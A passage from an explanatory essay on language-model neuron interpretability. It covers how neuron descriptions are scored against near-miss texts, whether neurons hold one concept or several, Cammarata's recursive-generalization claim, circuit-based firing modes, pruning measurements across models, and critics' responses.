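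| Other time words in the test | Precision of "time words" | F1 of "time words" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The neuron and the description are the same in every row, so the researcher should also report the result for each group. For example, "None of the 60 other time words activated the neuron" would stay true no matter how much unrelated text the test included.

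*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced detection scoring as a cheaper alternative to simulation. A judge model reads the description and a whole passage, and predicts whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. The negatives, passages where the unit doesn't fire, are usually random text. The study estimated that, with the same judge, scoring 100,000 features would cost about $590 with detection and $3,600 with the cheapest form of simulation. Detection and simulation agreed with human ratings about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.60.

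The study typically used 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, each 32 tokens long, so the non-activating passages totaled only 3,200 tokens. If a near miss such as "fortnight" accounts for one token in 10,000, it has about a 27% chance of appearing in them. Common words such as "later" are more likely to appear, but perhaps only a few times. The study says that the choice of non-activating examples needs more work. The 95% accuracy that Tigges and colleagues reported for their neuron descriptions also came from a comparison with random text.

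Random sampling of examples also makes the scores unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same sparse-autoencoder features with different random draws of activating examples, and measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. For simulation, that share was about zero in both models tested. For detection, it was 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. When the examples were kept fixed and only the descriptions were reworded, the share was above 0.8 for both methods, so the choice of examples caused much more of the instability than the wording did.

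One way to get near misses automatically is to take them from similar units. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes discrimination scoring. For each feature, this method finds the features that fire on the most similar set of texts, then pairs a text the feature fires on with a text one of these neighbours fires on. The score is how often a judge decides that the description fits the feature's own text better. If a calendar neuron's neighbour fires on "later" and "minute", the description "time words" would fit both texts equally well and score badly. In one existing collection, 101 features shared the description "plural nouns", which can't distinguish them from one another.

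This method depends on the model having a suitable neighbouring unit. If no other unit fires on durations, for instance, durations may never appear among the negative examples, and a researcher would have to add them by hand.

Comparing a feature with its neighbour can also reveal an exception that few people would think to test. In *DECODE* (2026), a participant compared examples from two sparse-autoencoder features. One fired on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the other fired only on "state". The first feature appeared to cover every "sta" word except "state". The description of each feature had seemed accurate, and the participant noticed the exception only through the comparison.

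## Does a typical neuron have one concept or several?

The tests covered so far are used to find the boundary between inputs that activate a neuron and related inputs that don't. A single boundary exists only if the inputs that activate the neuron are all examples of one concept.

If the invented calendar neuron also fired on oven temperatures, and 30 of every 100 strong activations came from recipes, the description "named parts of the calendar" would have a recall of at most 0.70, however carefully the researcher drew its boundary. A description broad enough to cover both subjects, such as "entries in a household notebook", would also include shopping lists and phone numbers, which don't activate the neuron. An accurate description would list two concepts, each with its own boundary. Testing durations and clock times would help the researcher find the calendar boundary, but wouldn't reveal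 that the neuron also fires on oven temperatures.

If nearly every neuron has one concept, a researcher can find it and then work out where it ends. But if most neurons have several unrelated concepts, the researcher has to keep searching after finding each one, with no obvious point to stop.

### The earlier case for mixed neurons

In 2023, the evidence favoured several concepts for most neurons, with some clear exceptions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained linear classifiers to detect features of the text using only k neurons, for different values of k. A single neuron tracks a feature closely if it does nearly as well as a hundred, whereas accuracy that keeps rising with k means the information is spread across many neurons. Early layers tended to represent features with combinations of neurons that each responded to several things, while middle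 layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to one property of the context, such as the language of the text. Because this method starts from a feature, it can identify a neuron that closely tracks French text, but further tests are needed to show that the neuron responds to no other concept.

Bricken and colleagues started from the neurons and got a much bleaker result. A rater scored how interpretable neurons from their small one-layer model were, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, according to Cammarata, who started the project.

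The usual explanation for why a neuron responds to several concepts was superposition, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. On this account, concepts share a neuron only because they rarely interfere with each other, so knowing one is almost no help in guessing the others.

But a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose a network has two neurons and represents two concepts, months and cheeses. A month gives both neurons an activation of 1, while a cheese gives the first neuron 1 and the second −1. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so later layers can tell months from cheeses perfectly, and the network has as many neurons as concepts. The first neuron still fires equally on both. Evidence against superposition is therefore not enough to show that each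 neuron has one concept.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes neurons in the older way, as polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in a way that depends on context. The paper presents this as background to its study of a one-layer model, not as a new measurement.

### Concepts that grow out of one another

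Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October 2026 he argued that he and others had misread the main examples. He thinks most apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron adds related concepts during training, as a branch grows smaller branches.

His example in a language model is the neuron that went from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". The first step follows the spelling and the second follows the meaning, so the first and last items share neither. Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily call it polysemantic. Its inputs make sense as a sequence in which each led to the next, even though they have no single feature in common.

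People can find a link between almost any two subjects, so if any link counts, recursive generalization can explain any neuron. One safeguard is to check saved copies of the model from different stages of training. If the neuron responded to "diy" before it responded to "do it yourself", the proposed path from the first to the second at least has the right order. Another safeguard would be to shuffle subjects between neurons and ask judges, who don't know which sets are real, to find the connections. If they linked the shuffled subjects as often as the real ones, their links for the real neurons would be little evidence for recursive generalization.

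An image neuron is a better test than the "iy" neuron because its proposed explanation rules out some images. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers often cited it as proof that unrelated concepts share neurons. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, reports that Cammarata re-examined the neuron's images and connections and found that it responds to a sharp V shape that opens outwards. It also fires for foxes' faces and some rising flames and jets of water, which the description "cats and cars" would not have predicted. Soft, rounded shapes tend to suppress it.

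Cammarata also tested what happens when a network has too few neurons, which is when superposition should appear. According to DeepTech深科技, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The layer had contained neurons for curves at particular angles. The few that remained responded to broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed rings, rather than to jumbles of unrelated shapes. He saw the same tendency in a more modern image network, which he trained at sizes differing by a factor of up to 300. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large version has separate neurons for specific cars.

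If language models behave this way, the breadth of a time concept should depend on the size of the model. A small model might have one neuron for all calendar names, while a large one has separate neurons for months and weekdays. This idea doesn't fully explain the score of 0 in Bricken and colleagues' model, though. That model had only 512 neurons, so we would expect broad concepts, but a rater should be able to form some hypothesis about a broad concept. Cammarata blames the architecture and weak tools for the messy last layer of InceptionV1. With a better architecture, and no change in size or training data, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. It is less clear whether the same faults account for the 2023 language-model results.

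### What the 90% figure counts

For Qwen3-32B, a larger relative of Qwen3-8B, Cammarata gives a rough estimate from preliminary audits:

| What the pole responds to | Share of poles |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

These percentages count poles, not whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) would have one main job at each pole, and such a neuron could still respond to two quite different things, one at each pole. Applied to the 884,736 poles of Qwen3-8B, even the small percentages would give about 62,000 poles with two jobs and between 18,000 and 35,000 that nobody understands.

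The number of concepts also depends on whether the researcher includes weak activations. When the Trump neuron fires weakly, the text may be about MAGA hats or people connected with Donald Trump. The Titanic neuron fires weakly on text about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. In Cammarata's experience, including weak activations mostly adds related subjects and seldom makes a neuron unintelligible. A graded description would then suit the Titanic neuron, such as "strongly the Titanic, weakly sea travel and machines of its time". A count would give one concept or three, depending on the cut-off.

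He notes that the percentage changes with depth in the network and with decisions such as whether to count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing. In samples he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. That standard is easier to meet than having one job, since a pole with two related jobs would pass.

In one of the essay's experiments, as reported by DeepTech深科技, AI agents read descriptions of 200 randomly chosen neurons. For each neuron, they wrote new texts that should activate it and near misses, which had a similar meaning but should not. Among the descriptions the agents could evaluate, 76% of the matching texts strongly activated the neuron, compared with 11% of the near misses. Near misses are a much harder test than random text, so this is good evidence that the descriptions capture something specific.

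It is weaker evidence for the 90%, because the agents wrote every text with the description in mind, so a second concept missing from the description would also be missing from the test. For example, the description "named parts of the calendar" could score perfectly for the neuron that fires on both calendar names and oven temperatures. About a quarter of the matching texts did not make the neuron fire strongly, which suggests that many descriptions were somewhat too broad or left out a condition.

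### Sorting a neuron's firings into groups

To count a neuron's concepts, a researcher needs a way to decide which of its activations belong together. One option is to group the activating texts by meaning. In *NeuronScope* (2026), an AI agent reads the passages that activate a neuron strongly and writes broad explanations meant to leave nothing out. A second agent breaks these into the simplest statements it can, and the procedure then clusters similar statements into separate "semantic modes".

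For the calendar neuron, a first explanation might be "months, days of the week and oven temperatures". Splitting it gives three statements, and clustering should group months with weekdays and keep oven temperatures separate. The approach suits neurons whose concepts have nothing in common, because it doesn't require one phrase to cover them all. But the number of concepts it finds depends on how similar two statements must be to be clustered together, and a strict setting would separate months from weekdays. Using passages with high activations also leaves out any concept that activates the neuron only moderately.

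In a November 2026 technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, group firings by what the network does with them. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLP blocks (the experts) and a router that chooses a few of them for each token.

Keeping only the 320 strongest neurons on each token, out of the 4,096 in the chosen experts (7.8%), and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. This is a reason to describe a neuron by its strong activations, but it isn't evidence that those activations share a concept, because a neuron could fire rarely and strongly on five unrelated subjects.

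The next stage looks at individual firings:

1. For a given firing, the researchers trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the output. These connections form a small circuit around the neuron.
2. They work out from the circuit what the neuron was doing in that context.
3. They cluster the circuits. Each cluster is a mode, meaning a group of firings in which the neuron plays a similar part.

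Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons had either a single mode or one whose causal effect far outweighed the rest. Where several modes mattered, there were few, and the researchers could describe each one. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit can put together inputs that look unrelated and split up inputs that look alike. The two prompts that fire the "John" neuron have different subjects, but they could fall into one mode if later neurons use its output in the same way both times. Conversely, the calendar neuron might respond to "June" through one set of earlier neurons in a diary and through another set in a legal deadline. If later layers also treated the two cases differently, a researcher would find two modes inside a concept as narrow as "months". A mode is therefore not quite the same as a concept in the sense of a rule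 that sorts inputs, and a single mode may have more than one boundary.

One of their examples is a Colorado neuron with a rare Tornado mode. The neuron might respond to both words because they share the ending "-ado" or because Colorado has many tornadoes. A researcher could test the first explanation with "avocado" and "bravado", and the second with hurricanes or hailstorms in Colorado. If the neuron fired on none of these but did fire on "tornado" in a passage about Kansas, neither explanation would fit, and "Colorado or tornado" would be the accurate description.

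A rare mode is also easy to miss. If it accounts for 1% of a neuron's strong firings, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 randomly chosen examples is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

With 300 examples, the chance of seeing the rare mode rises to about 95%. A list of the 20 passages that activate the neuron most strongly could do worse than a random sample if the rare mode never produces the highest activations.

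### How well the descriptions predict the neurons

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe each one. They tested the descriptions in three ways, which give different evidence about whether a neuron has a second concept.

The detection test, which had 95% accuracy against random text, is a weak check on breadth but is more useful for finding missing concepts. If half of the passages activated the neuron and the judge model raised no false alarms, 95% accuracy would mean that the description missed 10% of the activating passages. A description that left out the oven temperatures would miss 30% of the activating passages, which would lower accuracy to 85%. High detection accuracy therefore makes it unlikely that a typical neuron has a large undescribed concept, at least in the kind of text the passages came from. It doesn't show that the description contains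 only one concept, because a description can list two.

For the simulation test, the researchers used a description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, in the range where it fires strongly. Switching the neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, and substituting the simulated values repairs some of the damage. The simulated values repaired 73% of what the researchers took to be the most that could be repaired. With made-up numbers, if switching the neuron off raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, the simulated values would repair about 0.006. The test is demanding because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires as well as where. But it gives most weight to what the neuron does often and with large effects, so a description of the Colorado neuron that omitted tornadoes might score only slightly lower.

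In the last test, the agents used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive as prediction, but of all the tests it provides the least evidence about how many concepts a neuron has. An agent that believed the calendar neuron responded only to months could write a dense list of months and beat the corpus without discovering that the neuron also responds to weekdays.

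Some independent evidence supports concentrating on the neurons and firings with the largest effects. *do we need sparsity afterall*, a project on Gemma-2-2B, found that neurons with a large causal effect often had stable roles across prompts, such as keeping track of a person or thing. These roles did not show up when the analysis covered all neurons at once. The project took only about 20 hours and its conclusions were cautious, and the neurons it singled out may be easier to interpret than most.

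### Do other models need as few neurons?

The 2.9% result comes from one model. inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models, from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and measured how many neurons each had to keep on every token. Seventeen were dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLP blocks, and six were mixtures of experts. In all four dense families, the necessary share fell as the models grew, but the number rose:

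| Dense family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons kept at a token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Explaining everything the model does at one token therefore means reading about twenty times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest. The share matters more for describing a single neuron, because it is also the proportion of tokens at which the average neuron is among those kept.

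That second reading is hard to reconcile with narrow concepts. In the largest Gemma, the procedure keeps the average neuron at about one token in five, or one in ten for each pole if the poles split those tokens equally. Month names make up far less than 1% of most text, so at this cut-off the average pole can't be confined to a concept that narrow. Some neurons may raise the average because they are used almost everywhere, and the procedure keeps the strongest neurons without checking that each one matters. Even so, the results from the dense models allow for many more broad or mixed neurons than the 7.8% from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B suggests.

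That 7.8% also excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule. When they ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can make a neuron look more selective than it is. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective when they counted only the tokens that the router had sent to the neuron's expert. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the same tokens without the router, so the sorting accounted for much of the apparent precision. For example, if a router sent most calendar text to one expert, a neuron there that fired on any capitalised word could pass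 for a calendar neuron. A near miss such as "Paris" might also fail to fire the neuron only because it went to a different expert, so a researcher should check that the neuron's expert processed each test word. inneratom-ai have not tested for this effect on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where it may be weaker because the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

None of this directly contradicts the 90% estimate. The 23-model study measures how many neurons a model needs, and a neuron can be used often and still have one broad concept. The same group plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

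### Texts that nobody has tried

The number of concepts researchers find in a neuron also depends on the texts they use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts the Goodfire work as careful but asks what its prompts and documents contained. Interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate a model's behaviour in new situations, which is harder than explaining its behaviour on familiar text. The post suggests testing explanations on unusual input, including random strings of words, glitch tokens, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It proposes that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

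The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that neurons behave differently on such text. But the possibility is worth taking seriously, because BERT's neuron 221 seemed to be about songs, historical dates or briefcases depending on the corpus. A sample of 300 examples would probably expose a mode with a 1% share, but not if that mode appears only in system prompts and the sample consists of web pages. Researchers who report that a neuron has one concept should therefore say which kinds of text they searched.

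Other critics object to how much people have inferred from the essay. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who worked on *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture.

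These comments appeared about three weeks before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, which address part of Potts's complaint. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Knowing that a neuron responds to months doesn't explain how the model detects a month, why it needs the month at that point, or how thousands of other neurons combine with this one to produce an answer. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata says that some people have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

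### When should two things count as one concept?

Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone had the same data. The same neuron can have several concepts or one, depending on what a researcher counts:

| Neuron | Several concepts, counting by | One concept, counting by |
|---|---|---|
| "John" neuron | Subject: a password cracker and a Gospel | The word it promotes |
| Cat and car neuron | Object | The V shape |
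| "iy" neuron | What its inputs share now | The path by which it grew |
| Calendar neuron | Kind of word: months, weekdays, seasons, holidays | Named parts of the calendar |

A single concept from the right-hand column is better than several separate ones only if it correctly predicts cases that they don't. "Months and weekdays" and "named parts of the calendar" fit a list of months and weekdays equally well, but only the second predicts that "Easter" and "winter" will activate the neuron. If they do, one concept is the better description. If neither does, the researcher should report months and weekdays as two concepts, even though one phrase covers both. A researcher could also find one phrase for months and oven temperatures, perhaps "settings that come with a number", but it would wrongly predict that the neuron fires on radio frequencies and shoe sizes.

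By that standard, the V shape does well because it correctly predicted foxes and excluded rounded forms. "John" is promising but needs to be tested on other Johns. The growth of the "iy" neuron explains how it came to respond as it does, but doesn't predict what else should activate it. When drawing a boundary, it may therefore be more useful to treat the spelling and the phrase as two concepts, each with its own near misses.

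Whether the concepts that share a neuron are related is much more a question of fact. Shone and Dunlap's finding that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once suggests that they usually are, though it covers only what a neuron adds on a single occasion. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, gives theoretical reasons to doubt that MLP neurons pack unrelated features together. Linsefors expects such packing, called superposition, in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than it saved. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's MLP weights into simpler components and finds fewer active components than neurons. Such a network has no shortage of neurons, although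 each concept could still be spread across several of them, as in the examples of months and cheeses.

Training the same model twice from different random starting points would be a more direct test. If neurons group concepts arbitrarily, a neuron that responds to both months and oven temperatures in the first model should have no counterpart in the second, but if the groupings follow real relationships, combinations such as months and weekdays should appear in both.

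Whether a neuron's concepts are related matters to anyone trying to find the limits of what it responds to. If they are related, a researcher who starts from "June" and tests weekdays, seasons and holidays has a fair chance of finding them all. An unrelated concept could be anything, so only a broad search of other text would find it.
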